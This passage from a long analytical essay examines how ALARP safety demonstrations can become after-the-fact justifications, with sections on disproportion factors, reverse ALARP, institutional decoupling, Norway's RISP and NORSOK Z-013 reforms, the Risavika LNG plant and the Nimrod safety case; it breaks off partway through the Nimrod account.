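The disproportion factor leaves more room for choice because HSE has never fixed it, and HSE acknowledged in guidance since withdrawn that it was still unclear how the factor should rise with the risk. The shut-off valve costs five times its benefit, so the company can refuse it if the factor is three but must install it if the factor is six. An analyst who works out this ratio first can pick a factor that gives the answer the company wants and find some support for it in official guidance.

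A reviewer can look for the factor in the company's standing procedures and its other demonstrations. If it first appears in the calculation that rejects the measure, the analyst may have chosen it to justify the rejection. One document can reasonably use different factors, because the factor should rise with the risk, and HSE allowed assessors to raise it further where there were hospitals, children or elderly people nearby. A factor that is lower for larger risks, or that changes without explanation, is more worrying.

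### Reverse ALARP

A reverse ALARP argument applies the gross disproportion test to a safety measure the company already has. The arithmetic can look convincing, especially near the end of an installation's life. Suppose the fire pump on an offshore platform fails three years before the platform is due to close. The repair would cost £300,000, and a working pump prevents 0.004 expected deaths a year, or 0.012 in the time remaining. At £2 million per death prevented, the benefit is £24,000, and with a disproportion factor of six the company would not have to spend more than £144,000. The repair costs more than that, so by this calculation the company can leave the pump broken.

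Oil & Gas UK rejects this kind of argument outright. A company must meet established good practice, or provide an equivalent, before it compares costs with benefits. The guidance treats repairing the pump as good practice because it was installed originally, however short the platform's remaining life. The only exception it gives is where the original reason for the measure has gone, for example because the company has removed the hazard. The guidance is not mandatory, but its position carries some weight because it comes from the industry's trade association, whose members would save money by using the argument.

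It is questionable whether a measure counts as good practice just because somebody installed it. A company may once have fitted something that went well beyond good practice, or that engineers now regard as useless. A company that has to maintain every such measure for as long as the hazard exists has a reason not to install extra protection voluntarily. This is a reason to let companies remove a measure after showing that it never did much good. It does not help the owner of the fire pump, who accepts in the calculation that the pump would save lives.

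The starting point of the company's calculation is also a problem, because it treats the platform without a working pump as normal and the repair as an improvement. If the calculation started from the platform as designed, the company would be proposing to accept more risk to save £300,000. Switching off a working pump for that reason would be hard to justify, and the people on the platform are in the same danger whether the pump is switched off or broken. Starting from the broken pump also rewards neglected maintenance, much as counting the cost of rework rewards delay.

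A reviewer can look for reverse ALARP by comparing successive safety cases for the same installation. A measure may appear in one and be missing from the next, or may have been "temporarily unavailable" for years. The reviewer can then ask whether the hazard has gone or whether another measure now gives the same protection.

### What a reviewer can look for

The table lists the signs with the most plausible innocent explanation for each.

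| Sign | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| All the documents are dated after the design freeze | The file contains only final versions, or the plant is old and never had a written case | Drafts, minutes and the dates of the calculations |
| No rejected option was ever feasible | The team rejected the serious options earlier | Concept selection records |
| No recommendation changed the design | Designers acted on safety advice before anyone wrote it up | Drawings from before and after each safety review |
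| Results fall just inside a limit | Engineers designed to the limit | Whether the margin exceeds the uncertainty |
| Every revised assumption lowered the risk | The first estimates were deliberately cautious | Whether revision stopped once the result passed |
| One measure fails against several hazards | The method takes hazards one at a time | The measure's total benefit |
| The disproportion factor first appears in the final calculation | The company had no standard factor | Its other demonstrations |
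| An earlier measure has disappeared | The hazard has gone, or an equivalent measure is in place | The previous safety case and maintenance records |

Dates are the easiest sign to check, but they show only when someone wrote a document, not why. Revisions that all lower the risk estimate are better evidence of purpose, though they can also mislead. If six revisions were each as likely to raise the estimate as to lower it, all six would lower it only once in 64 times. But the odds are not usually even. Oil & Gas UK recommends cautious estimates where an accident could be severe, and better information will tend to bring those down. Menon and colleagues point out that further analysis can lower a risk estimate without any change to the system. The evidence is stronger if the analyst studied the pessimistic assumptions closely and left the optimistic ones alone.

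A demonstration can also be poor without showing any of these signs. Miller reports that companies have built installations with welded joints instead of flanges (bolted pipe connections) because fewer flanges gave a lower calculated risk. He thinks this made the installations less safe, because flanges make equipment easier to isolate, inspect and maintain. A reviewer who checked only whether any recommendation had changed the design would not have found this problem.

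The support for these signs comes from reasoning and individual cases. HSE's 26 case studies illustrate mistakes, so they cannot show how often the same signs appear in sound work. Miller reports variation between analysts but does not test the signs. In a proper test, reviewers would judge demonstrations whose history was known from other evidence but hidden from them. The set would have to include plenty of sound demonstrations to show how often the signs raise false alarms.

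False alarms could be common. Suppose 30 out of 100 demonstrations are post hoc justifications, and a sign appears in 24 of those and in 28 of the 70 sound ones. Of the 52 demonstrations with the sign, only 24, less than half, would be post hoc justifications. Finding a second sign would help much only if it had a different cause. A team that began its analysis late will probably have both late documents and no design changes, so the second sign adds little to the first. An unexplained disproportion factor does not follow from a late start in the same way, so finding one as well would be stronger evidence.

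## Why organisations produce safety documents that change nothing

Sociologists have offered several explanations for why a company pays for an ALARP justification that can no longer affect the design, and why a regulator accepts it. An analyst may fit the numbers to protect a design, but that explains neither decision. Most of the sociologists' explanations do not require anyone to be dishonest. The explanations lead to different predictions about when late ALARP justifications will appear and what would stop them.

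### Documents adopted for legitimacy

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, proposed that organisations adopt formal procedures to gain legitimacy as well as to coordinate work. Laws, professions and public opinion define what a properly run organisation looks like. An organisation that fits the definition gains legitimacy, which brings it money, approval and protection from blame, whether or not the procedures work. One of their examples is the no-smoking sign, which a company needs to avoid a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces it. Another is the economic analysis that helps to sell a plan to investors, though "no one may read, understand, or believe" it. If the plan fails, managers can point to the analysis to show that they decided prudently.

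General rules often fit particular jobs badly, and following them takes time. Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations cope by decoupling, or separating their formal structure from what staff actually do. Managers delegate the procedure to professionals, leave its goals vague and avoid close inspection. Outsiders such as government agencies and accrediting bodies tend to accept this, because inspection implies that somebody may be incompetent or acting in bad faith.

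The same thing could happen with ALARP. The law requires a company to show that it has considered further measures, and a document of the recognised kind seems to meet the requirement. A consultant can write it while the designers keep to the construction schedule. If Meyer and Rowan are right, a company is likely to produce the demonstration when somebody outside wants it, whatever stage the design has reached. Demonstrations from different companies are likely to look alike because their writers follow the same guidance, even though the companies' design practices vary. Some are also likely to include promises to study a measure in the next phase. Meyer and Rowan list promising reform as one way to handle a conflict between rules and work, but only a partial solution, because a company that promises reform admits that its present arrangements are inadequate.

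They expect decoupling to be most common where outsiders cannot easily judge results. Major accidents are an extreme case because they are so rare. Suppose one plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious explosion each year and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Over 25 years, the more dangerous plant has about a 97.5% chance of no explosion and the safer one about 99.75%. The two will almost certainly have the same record despite a tenfold difference in risk, so a regulator has to rely heavily on documents.

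A more ordinary explanation for lateness is that a QRA needs details that designers have not yet settled. If that were the only cause, companies would write demonstrations earlier once their engineers had methods that worked with early information. If companies write demonstrations for legitimacy, better methods would make little difference until a regulator or customer refused to approve a concept without one. Both causes may affect the same project.

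Meyer and Rowan's paper is theoretical, and many of its examples are schools and hospitals. Later researchers looked for decoupling in company records and interviews. Westphal and Zajac, in *Explaining institutional decoupling*, followed large American corporations over six years, while outsiders were pressing them to show more control over their managers. Many adopted programmes to buy back their own shares. Some then bought the shares, but for others the programme remained mostly symbolic. De Bree and Stoopendaal (2018) describe a similar gap in healthcare, where practice still differs from the protocols and accreditations on paper.

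Decoupling need not be deliberate. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through*, studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. Companies under identical pressure decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination from the centre, the gap between policy and practice was sometimes intentional and sometimes emerged without anyone planning it. A late ALARP demonstration might likewise come from a manager who wants protection from blame, or from a project office and a safety department working to separate timetables.

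ALARP justifications are harder to check than share buybacks. A researcher can compare the shares a company promised to buy with the shares it bought, but a company that concludes it need do nothing more to reduce a risk has promised no action to check.

### Policy without practice, and practice without result

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that researchers had concentrated on policy–practice decoupling, in which an organisation ignores its own policies. They thought means–ends decoupling, in which an organisation follows its policy without achieving the policy's purpose, had become more common and more serious.

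Suppose the company with the invented chemical plant requires an ALARP review before the board approves a layout. If the board approves layout C in March and the reviewers first meet in November, that is policy–practice decoupling. But suppose the reviewers meet in February, as required, and spend three weeks filling in worksheets for 200 hazards, one at a time. They reject the shut-off valve five times because no single hazard justifies its price. This is means–ends decoupling, because everyone has followed the rule and the plant is no safer.

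A reviewer could tell from its date that the November meeting came too late. The February meeting would pass any check on timing, but its method is at fault, so holding it in January would not help. If a regulator responds to late demonstrations only by setting earlier deadlines, it may therefore get demonstrations that are on time but just as useless.

Bromley and Powell expect organisations whose practices are poorly connected to their goals to become more complex, reform themselves perpetually and divert resources from their main goals. A company might answer each criticism of its ALARP reviews with another form or a new coordinator. They based these conclusions on a review of existing research and did not count cases in safety engineering. Some theorists also object to grouping this gap between means and ends with the gap between policy and practice. Meyer and Rowan asked how observers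 come to regard an organisation as legitimate, whereas a gap between means and ends concerns whether a practice works. The distinction matters for ALARP because meeting records can show whether a review took place, but it takes an engineer to judge whether that review could have found a safer design.

Safety researchers call one form of diverted effort "safety clutter", meaning activities and paperwork that accumulate in the name of safety without making the work safer. *Decluttering Safety*, an interview-based paper from RMIT University in Melbourne, discusses it in Australian construction. The industry employs 9% of the country's workers but had 23% of work-related deaths in 2023, despite extensive safety management systems. Those figures show that construction is dangerous, but not how much of the paperwork is useless, because the industry might have had more deaths without it. Still,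 a week spent on worksheets for minor hazards leaves an engineer less time to check the controls against fatal ones.

### Plans for dangers nobody can control

The sociologist Lee Clarke studied plans for disasters such as a nuclear meltdown, a giant oil spill and a nuclear attack. *Mission Improbable* (1999) uses his term "fantasy document" for a plan that signals control over a danger nobody knows how to control. Such a plan has no chance of working, but it gives both the organisation and the public a symbol of order.

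One of Clarke's cases is Prince William Sound in Alaska, where tankers loaded oil from the Trans-Alaska Pipeline. Alyeska, the consortium that ran the pipeline and its terminal, had an oil spill contingency plan that government agencies had approved. He found the accepted clean-up strategies unrealistic. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in the sound and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. State officials could tell on the first day that Alyeska was not carrying out the approved plan.

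If that had been the only problem, this would be a case of policy–practice decoupling. But Clarke argues that the plan could not have worked anyway, and its defenders ended up supporting his argument. They pointed out that the plan's reviewers had known that even a smaller hypothetical spill would put oil on the shoreline, with every clean-up method available and in ideal conditions. A catastrophic spill would do much more damage. The agencies had therefore approved a plan whose own scenarios showed that it could not protect the coast. The word "fantasy" is also not a perfect fit, because anyone who read the scenarios could learn this. The public's reassurance would have come from knowing that an approved plan existed.

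The writer of a fantasy document claims a protection that does not exist. Such documents should be most common where an activity will go ahead even though nobody can control its worst accidents. Most ALARP demonstrations are about measures that engineers know how to build, so Clarke's idea fits them less well. At the chemical plant, the analyst defending layout C has to explain away a safer layout that would work.

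An analyst can combine the two, however, by using an unrealistic emergency plan to reject a real measure. Layout B's extra cost was 2.5 times its benefit, below Locke's factor of three for workers, so the company had to build it. Suppose the analyst assumes that, without B, an evacuation plan would still save three-quarters of the people B protects. B's benefit falls to a quarter and the ratio rises to 10, well above the factor of three. If the evacuation could never work, the company has rejected a sound measure because of a fantasy document.

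Clarke chose his cases from plans for the worst disasters, so they cannot show how common fantasy documents are. After BP's 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the magazine Grist introduced an interview with him by reporting that he would call most corporate contingency plans fantasy documents. That claim is far broader than his cases can support.

### Documents that let work begin

In *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks*, Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2022) use the term "enabling device" for a document that allows work to start. For example, a contract may forbid work until a risk assessment exists, so somebody writes one and the work goes ahead. People then believe that somebody has dealt with the risk, whether or not anyone has. Hutchinson and colleagues argue that writing an assumption down makes it seem more real, and that a document can satisfy the need to solve a problem without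 anyone solving it. Managers may eventually manage the document instead of the hazard, which is close to what the review of the Nimrod fire called "paper safety".

A late ALARP demonstration fits this description well. When the design is finished, the regulator's acceptance of the safety case may be one of the few remaining obstacles. If so, managers would track whether the demonstration is complete and lose interest once the regulator accepts it. A company that reopened its demonstration whenever an important assumption changed would be evidence against this explanation. The paper is theoretical, so it does not show how often documents work this way.

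*Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) distinguishes "safety work", meaning activities whose main purpose is to manage safety, such as writing a risk assessment, from the "safety of work", meaning the prevention of injury. The safety of work is very hard to measure, so organisations offer evidence of safety work instead. Rae and Provan conclude that safety work is primarily a performance, though it may also prevent injuries.

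Their model divides safety work into four types, which *Smoke Screen Safety*, a critical blog post, summarises:

- **Social:** affirming that the organisation values safety.
- **Demonstrated:** proving safety to outsiders.
- **Administrative:** setting rules and following them.
- **Physical:** changing the working environment.

Dividing safety work into categories is useful for ALARP. Writing the demonstration is demonstrated safety work, while moving the control room is physical safety work, and the law can require both. The blogger rejects the division, arguing that safety is about helping people tackle risk and treating them ethically.

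Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, closely studied how safety professionals spend their time in their own workplaces. The professionals concentrated on social, demonstrated and administrative work and found physical safety work difficult within their organisations. They often could not state an objective for their tasks, and line managers' objectives took priority over their advice. A study of this kind can show how the pattern arises, but not how widespread it is. Safety professionals are also not necessarily the people who choose between plant layouts.

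Even so, the finding suggests a cause for late demonstrations that has little to do with legitimacy. A safety department with no say over the design will mostly produce documents, because it can finish those without the designers' help. Researchers could test this by comparing companies where a safety engineer can hold up approval of a design with companies where the engineer can only comment on it.

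### Audits of the checking system

An audit may fail to catch documents that have no effect. The accounting scholar Michael Power argued that audits often examine an organisation's system of checking rather than the underlying work. In an ALARP audit, the auditor might confirm that the company has a procedure, that a qualified person chaired the review and that someone has closed every action. None of this would show whether layout B was reasonably practicable. If the auditor finds an unsigned worksheet, the company can correct the fault by signing it, without reconsidering its rejection of the shut-off valve.

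Organisations are more likely to produce safety documents that change nothing when audit criteria are generic, because those criteria may have little to do with the main risks at a particular site. A manager whose bonus depends on the audit score also has good reason to fix whatever the auditor counts.

Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, examined what investigators mean when they blame poor auditing after an accident. Peter Bateman, editor of a New Zealand safety magazine, summarised Hutchinson's research as showing that audits did not effectively detect the weak signals that come before a disaster and served more as a source of comfort. Accident reports are a biased source for judging audits in general, because investigators have no reason to write about an audit that led a company to fix a problem in time. The signals also look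 clearer to investigators because they already know what happened.

Regulators can encourage the same habit, because an inspector who asks only for documents gives companies a reason to put their effort into them. In the 2020 Comcare talk *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety*, Provan and Rae asked Australian inspectors what evidence they rely on when they try to influence frontline work by regulating management systems.

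Companies also keep records in case somebody blames them later. *Artefacts of risk management* (2016), an article in the London School of Economics magazine *Risk & Regulation*, raises the possibility that using risk registers this way distracts people from managing the risks, but doesn't measure the effect. HSE expects a company's ALARP justification to mention the options it rejected, but an engineer who imagines an inquiry examining the file has a reason to leave out a good one.

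### The case for ceremonial documents

Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether decoupled organisations are effective overall. They thought that staff who commit to an organisation's public image may also work hard behind the scenes to make it true, and that in the long run this could be more effective than tight control. Something similar could happen with ALARP. A company that hires engineers only to satisfy the regulator still employs people who know how to look for safer designs and can quote its own policy to a project manager who ignores it. Audits can help in the same way, as when hospital staff use audit data to raise problems with their managers.

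The plan for Prince William Sound eventually became more than a symbol. After the spill, the authorities gave Alyeska 38 days to meet new requirements, including a two-hour limit for starting to contain and recover oil. Alyeska risked having to close the terminal if it failed. Industry experts and lawyers drafted an interim plan with a much stronger response system, modelled on the one at the Sullom Voe oil terminal in Shetland, and many of the plan's elements later became state law. But this happened after a disaster and under threat of closure, so it is weak evidence that ceremonial plans improve by themselves.

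A document can also be useful without changing the design. Rae and Provan argue that an organisation has to convince outsiders that it is doing enough for safety, or they will stop it from operating. The document can also help staff coordinate. If it records that the safety argument depends on a particular shut-off valve, the maintenance crew knows that repairs to that valve cannot wait. The document might prevent an accident this way even if the analyst wrote it long after the design freeze.

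Public reassurance is harder to defend as a benefit, because people who feel safe have less reason to press for a safer plant. Reassurance does them good only if the argument is true. Neither reassurance nor better maintenance is evidence that the company has taken every reasonably practicable measure.

### Telling a ritual from a sound design

Designers sometimes think about safety so thoroughly from the start that a later review finds nothing to change. The resulting document may look exactly like one from a review that could never have changed anything. To tell the two documents apart, a regulator would need to know whether the design was sound and whether the review would have changed it if it had not been.

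The regulator could test the design by giving an independent team the information available at concept selection, without revealing which layout the company chose, and asking it to look for reasonably practicable safety measures. The team would have to use the prices of that time, because otherwise the cost of rework would again determine which measures counted as reasonably practicable. If the team found no such measures missing from the company's design, the design was probably sound, even if nobody at the company had read the ALARP demonstration.

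The regulator could test the review by planting known flaws in a copy of the design. If a careful review finds 80% of such flaws and a ritual one finds 10%, then out of ten planted flaws the careful review should find about eight and the ritual one about one. Two flaws would be too few, because a ritual review would find at least one 19% of the time. The regulator would also have to check whether the company would act on the findings, since a good review that managers ignore does not make the plant safer.

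| | Reviewers find most planted flaws and managers would act | Reviewers miss most of them, or managers would not act |
|---|---|---|
| Independent team finds no missing measure | Sound design and a working review | Sound design and a ritual review |
| Independent team finds a missing measure | Working review that failed on this design | Poor design and a ritual review |

Planting flaws in a design to test its reviewers may overstate how well they work, because planted flaws may be easier to spot than real ones and reviewers who suspect a test may work harder than usual. Checking the company's past projects costs less. If its reviews have never led to a costly change, the reviewers' approval is weak evidence that a design is safe, unless early drawings show that the designers removed the hazards before the review.

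## Offshore oil and gas: risk analyses finished after the decision

In 2015 a group of Norwegian oil companies reviewed how they used risk analysis and concluded that it often came too late for the decisions it was supposed to inform. Norwegian law differs from British law, but companies there also divide risks into three bands and use the term ALARP for their duty in the middle one. They have spent a decade trying to do the analysis earlier.

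### Where the analysis falls in a project

An offshore project passes through several decision gates, where the operator and its partners decide whether to commit more money. *Study of field development projects on the Norwegian continental shelf* (Hatlestad, 2019) lists four. The operator has chosen a concept by the second gate. The partners decide to build at the third and to start production at the fourth.

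During front-end engineering and design (FEED), engineers turn the chosen concept into a technical basis for the main contracts. Detailed design follows, then construction. The "as-built" documents describe the platform as the yard completed it.

Norwegian projects have traditionally had a risk analysis at four stages, according to Offshore Norge's *JIP* (2019), the main report of a joint industry project. The analysis at concept selection is qualitative. The first quantitative risk analysis (QRA) comes during front-end engineering design (FEED), and analysts repeat it for the detailed design and again for the finished platform. Engineers also settle the layout by the end of FEED, so if the first QRA runs late, its results arrive after the layout is fixed. By the time of the last QRA, the platform is too expensive to redesign.

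### The 2015 work group

The trade association Norwegian Oil and Gas, now called Offshore Norge, set up the 2015 group, which had 11 members, seven of them from six oil companies. The group's December memo, Norwegian Oil and Gas' *Enhanced risk assessment and management* (2015), says risk analysis has taught the industry a great deal about fires, explosions and good design. But the computer models had become so detailed that they needed information designers did not yet have, and they took a long time to set up and run. Companies also started each analysis almost from scratch, even for familiar kinds of platform.

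The group found that companies often made decisions before completing the analyses meant to support them. The analyses then served "primarily as a verification tool rather than as decision support". In many cases, project management and risk analysis had become more or less separate activities.

This was the judgement of experienced practitioners, who did not count projects, so "often" could mean a third of decisions or nearly all of them. Their judgement carries some weight because the companies were criticising their own practice. But the group also wanted to cut costs and recommended simpler analyses, which are easier to argue for if the elaborate ones have little value.

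The memo also does not show that the late analyses were post hoc justifications. An analyst who checks a finished design may find that it fails. This evidently happened, because the industry later claimed, as one benefit of simpler methods, that projects would avoid late design changes prompted by late risk analyses. Those changes were expensive, but they show that some late analyses did test the designs.

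### Coarser models, delivered earlier

The industry's main response was a project called Risk Informed Decision Support in Development Projects (RISP), which ran in 2018 and 2019. Seven oil companies sponsored it, and seven consultancies and engineering firms did most of the work. They aimed to give designers usable safety requirements when they needed them, based on what the industry had learned from earlier platforms.

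Under Norwegian rules, an accident with a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 or more must not destroy a main safety function, such as the escape routes. RISP estimates that a large process module has an initial fire fed by more than 30 kg of fuel a second about 0.7 times in 10,000 years, which is below that limit. It therefore tells designers to make the escape routes, muster area and means of evacuation survive a 30 kg/s fire for between 15 and 60 minutes. An engineer can use that figure before anyone has drawn the pipework. For a supply ship approaching the platform, the design case is a head-on collision with the largest vessel at four metres a second.

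Such figures are safe to use only on platforms similar to the ones they came from. RISP therefore gives each model a "validity envelope", a set of conditions that the design has to meet. The technology must be proven, and engineers must understand the causes and effects of the accident. The team checks these conditions in structured workshops, separately for each hazard and each area of the platform. It might therefore use the simple model for fires in one module but need a special study for explosions in the same module. RISP offers no new methods for designs outside the envelope.

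RISP drops the as-built QRA for designs that meet its conditions. Offshore Norge says that recommendations "should not be subjected to scrutiny, reconsiderations or reassessment later in the project" unless their basis has changed. The project team must track changes and verify that the design still meets the conditions.

### Objections to RISP

If the team wrongly decides at the start that its design is ordinary, dropping the final QRA removes a full analysis that might have exposed the mistake. The people who make this decision may also want the cheaper method. Some of RISP's participants had found that having to verify the finished platform kept project teams committed to safety during construction. The participants recommended checking at the as-built stage that the design fulfils every safety assumption. This check can catch a broken assumption, but not necessarily a hazard that nobody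 identified in the workshop.

RISP also concentrates on the loads a platform must withstand. Offshore Norge acknowledges that the models are less useful for making accidents less likely or for inherently safer design. A project team could therefore receive all its fire and collision loads on time even if nobody had looked for a layout that holds less gas. ALARP requires them to look for one, and RISP's participants listed compliance with ALARP among the matters that might need more work.

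According to their report, the project also failed to record disagreements between experts and only partly opened the basis of its models to review, although it had promised to do both. The validity envelope still needed a precise description. RISP's claim to be at least as safe as existing practice rests on the participants' own view that they had chosen cautious values.

The project also postponed its discussions with the unions, whose members live and work on the platforms. Workers had a direct interest in the as-built analysis, because the 2015 group had said that one of its purposes was to show operating staff how the safety barriers work and which accidents those barriers can handle. The regulator took part as an observer and supported the initiative. The sponsors and their suppliers stood to save money from simpler analyses, but the workers would bear the risk of any mistake. RISP's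 final recommendations included involving the unions.

### The 2024 standard

RISP's methods have since entered NORSOK Z-013, the main Norwegian standard for offshore risk analysis. The industry reissued the RISP report with updated models in October 2023, and Offshore Norge's *JIP* (2023) lists RISP as a reference for the standard's revision. The revised standard replaced the 2010 edition in 2024.

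Sandøy, who had been a member of the 2015 work group, presented the new requirements at the launch (*NORSOK Z-013:2024*, 2024). The table compares the new requirements with the traditional sequence.

| Phase | Traditional analysis | What the 2024 standard asks of the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Concept selection | Qualitative | Show how the concepts differ in risk, and inform the layout |
| FEED | First QRA | Inform design decisions and the choice of safety barriers |
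| Detailed design | Updated QRA | Check that assumptions and methods are still valid |
| Operation | As-built QRA available for reference | Give staff a good understanding of risk, and inform later changes |

The analysts must also state at the outset which decisions their work will support and when the decision-makers need it. A reviewer can then spot a late analysis much more easily by comparing that date with the delivery date.

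Companies do not have to adopt RISP, however. Sandøy describes two camps, the "RISP-ians" and the "probabilists", and the standard allows both approaches. A probabilist can use the simple models only for urgent design questions and still produce a full QRA, updating it regularly once the platform is running. Companies willing to pay for this keep the later check.

The regulator, Havtil, wanted more timely analyses but was wary of how companies might use the new freedom. At the same launch, Heide (2024) explained in *Revidert NORSOK Z-013* that the regulator expected companies not to "analyse themselves away from" the accident loads a platform has to withstand, or search the standard for loopholes that let them accept poorer solutions. RISP's participants had also expected many projects to challenge the early safety requirements later to save money, perhaps with other methods of analysis.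 A project could then get its safety requirements on time and still commission a late, detailed analysis to justify removing them.

With the simplified methods, a team may conclude that a new platform is at least as safe as similar ones already in use. In *Does the 2024 version of the NORSOK Z-013 standard bridge the gap*, Lorentzen-Styr, Bjørnsen and Røyksund (2025) welcomed much of the revision but found very little scientific guidance on how to make such comparisons. The comparison also does not show that the risk is ALARP, because similar platforms may share a hazard that their designers could have removed at little cost. The standard addresses this by requiring the team to consider whether the risk is ALARP as well as whether it meets fixed limits, and to document the measures it assessed.

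The methods are still only partly open. RISP's sponsors wanted them to be openly available to the industry, but Standards Norway's *NORSOK Z-013:2024* (2024) refers to an explosion tool, RispEx, and directs readers to DNV, a consultancy, to buy it. It is also unclear how much the unions' role improved. Employers, unions and government develop NORSOK standards together, but Sandøy's closing slide credits 11 people, all listed under companies or the regulator. Some may have been union members, and the unions may have commented on drafts.

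The Norwegian government did not have to change its regulations to allow this. RISP's participants had found no direct conflict with the regulations, which do not explicitly require companies to calculate risk. According to Heide, the regulations refer to Z-013 without making it compulsory, but a company that uses another method must achieve at least the same level of safety. As of June 2026, the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Management Regulations*, which cover risk analysis, had not changed since the December 2024 version. Lorentzen-Styr and colleagues point out that practice may not match the standard, and they call for a study of the standard's effects. Until someone does that study, there is little basis for saying that Norwegian companies now finish their analyses before they decide.

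### An LNG plant beside a ferry terminal

At a plant in Risavika, near Stavanger, the full risk analysis of the actual design came after the permit. The energy company Lyse and its partner Skangass planned to cool natural gas there until it became liquid (LNG), store it, and send it out by ship and lorry. Because it was onshore, the plant came under Norway's major-accident regulations and the civil protection directorate, DSB, instead of the petroleum regulator. Those regulations did not prescribe a method of analysis, and one of the two standards that seemed relevant was an earlier edition of the offshore industry's Z-013.

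Vatn's (2009) report for the research institute SINTEF, *Risiko og beslutningsprosesser i forbindelse med LNG-anlegget i Risavika i Sola kommune*, reviewed the case. The first QRA, from April 2007, assumed a general process design. DSB relied on this analysis when granting a permit in December 2007. A second QRA, completed in August 2008, was the first to analyse the plant the companies meant to build. Construction was under way by the time Vatn finished writing in December 2008.

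In the second QRA, the risk to people living nearby was far below Lyse's limits. But a ferry terminal a few hundred metres from the plant put the risk of an accident with many deaths in the middle of the ALARP band. Vatn did not investigate how the plant and the terminal came to be so close. People at public meetings blamed unclear responsibilities and poor coordination.

DSB kept control after issuing the permit. It required an updated analysis of the finished plant, with acceptable results, and a safety report that DSB had to accept before the plant could start. By then, however, moving the plant would cost far more than in 2007.

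Vatn also found weaknesses in the second QRA. It did not show how much blast pressure or heat each accident would produce at different distances, so nobody could use it to work out how strong the terminal needed to be. It also did not give the risk of a major accident separately for each group of people. Its leak rates were general averages that took no account of how well Lyse would maintain the plant. Vatn noted that this is usual in such analyses, but wanted Lyse to follow it up once the plant was running.

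Lyse responded by ordering a further study of blast pressures to check the risk at the terminal and consider more protection. The first analysis had used the British limit for the risk to individual members of the public, and Lyse had already adopted a stricter limit after that analysis. A company adjusting its criteria to fit a design would be expected to loosen them.

Vatn thought that Lyse was by then doing a good job of reducing the risk. However, SINTEF was not fully independent, because Lyse had hired it to help with the public debate. It also did not formally verify the analyses or examine what had happened before April 2008, so its favourable verdict applies to the later work to reduce the risk and does not establish whether the original choice of site was sound.

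The risk researcher Jan Erik Vinnem was a harsher critic, and attacked the approval process in a 2008 report. His later article on the case, *Risk analysis and risk acceptance criteria in the planning processes* (2010), concluded that the Norwegian system was fragile because it depended on a conscientious and open-minded developer. If the developer was neither, the authorities might be unable to put things right. He thought it would be more robust for authorities to define tolerable risk themselves, as some other countries do.

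That remedy alone would probably not have changed much at Risavika. Lyse's limits for accidents with many deaths already matched the British ones, and the plant was within them. Stricter limits, such as the guideline values used in the Netherlands, could have made a difference if DSB had applied them before granting the permit. In August 2008 they would have come after the site was settled, as the QRA did. Vinnem is more convincing on the weakness of the authorities, since DSB issued its permit without an analysis of the real design.

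### Changes made after a late analysis

Even so, the second QRA led to changes. Lyse had planned for control-room operators to stop the loading of ships and lorries when a gas alarm sounded, which the analysts expected to take ten minutes. The company decided to automate the shutdown, cutting the time to 15 to 30 seconds. With a steady leak of 20 kg a second (an invented figure), this would reduce the LNG released before shutdown from 12 tonnes to at most 0.6 tonnes.

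Lyse also adopted cameras that can detect gas clouds, remotely controlled fire pumps, and more fireproofing on the tanks. Together with the automatic shutdown, these measures were expected to halve the risk of a major accident. The company was still studying whether water jets could steer a gas cloud away from the terminal, which might reduce the risk to the lowest band.

SINTEF suggested the more drastic step of placing gas detectors 30 to 50 metres from the terminal and having them ignite an approaching cloud before it reached the passengers. Vatn thought this might make the worst accidents at least ten times less frequent, but admitted that it would put people near the plant in more danger and raised ethical problems. Lyse declined to consider it because it went against accepted industry practice.

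These substantial improvements are evidence that a late analysis is not always a formality. But this one came too late to be much use in choosing the site, and none of the improvements put more distance between the LNG and the ferry passengers. More distance would have protected people even if the detectors and pumps failed.

Lyse may also have needed to prove less than a British company would to reject a measure. According to Vatn, many Norwegian companies use ordinary cost-benefit analysis in the ALARP band, without asking whether the cost is grossly disproportionate, so the cost of even a small amount of rework may be enough to rule a measure out.

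Britain faced late safety arguments on a larger scale after explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. New regulations required offshore operators to write safety cases, including for platforms that had been producing for years. Operators of these existing platforms could still add valves, protect crew shelters, and change working practices. Some improvements of that period had other causes, because the disaster itself had prompted operators to act and separate regulations in 1989 dealt with emergency valves on pipelines. A fair evaluation would compare what each operator changed after analysing its own platform with what it had already planned or been ordered to do.

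## Defence: the Nimrod safety case and what followed

Like North Sea operators, the Ministry of Defence (MOD) and its contractors had to write safety cases for equipment designed long before. In September 2002 the MOD introduced regulations requiring safety cases for aircraft and other military equipment, including the Nimrod, which had flown maritime patrols for the RAF since 1969. The MOD and its contractors finished the Nimrod's safety case in March 2005. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died.

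The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister known for aviation cases, to examine the causes, including how the safety case had been compiled. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), made 90 recommendations, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. He concluded that a careful safety case would have exposed the danger and prevented the accident.

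### How the fire hazard built up

The fire started at a pipe called the cross-feed duct. The Journal of Petroleum Technology explains that the duct carried hot air from one engine to another, so that crews could shut engines down in flight and restart them. The duct ran through a compartment beside the No. 7 fuel tank. Engineers called this a dry bay, although it contained fuel couplings, which join lengths of pipe and can leak.

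Hawker Siddeley fitted the duct in about 1969. Ten years later British Aerospace added an extra air-conditioning system that drew its hot air through the same duct, so the duct was then routinely in use throughout a flight. In about 1989 British Aerospace fitted permanent equipment for refuelling in the air. During refuelling, the No. 1 tank could overflow through a valve just in front of the dry bay. The fuel could then run back along the outside of the fuselage and seep in through joints and seals.

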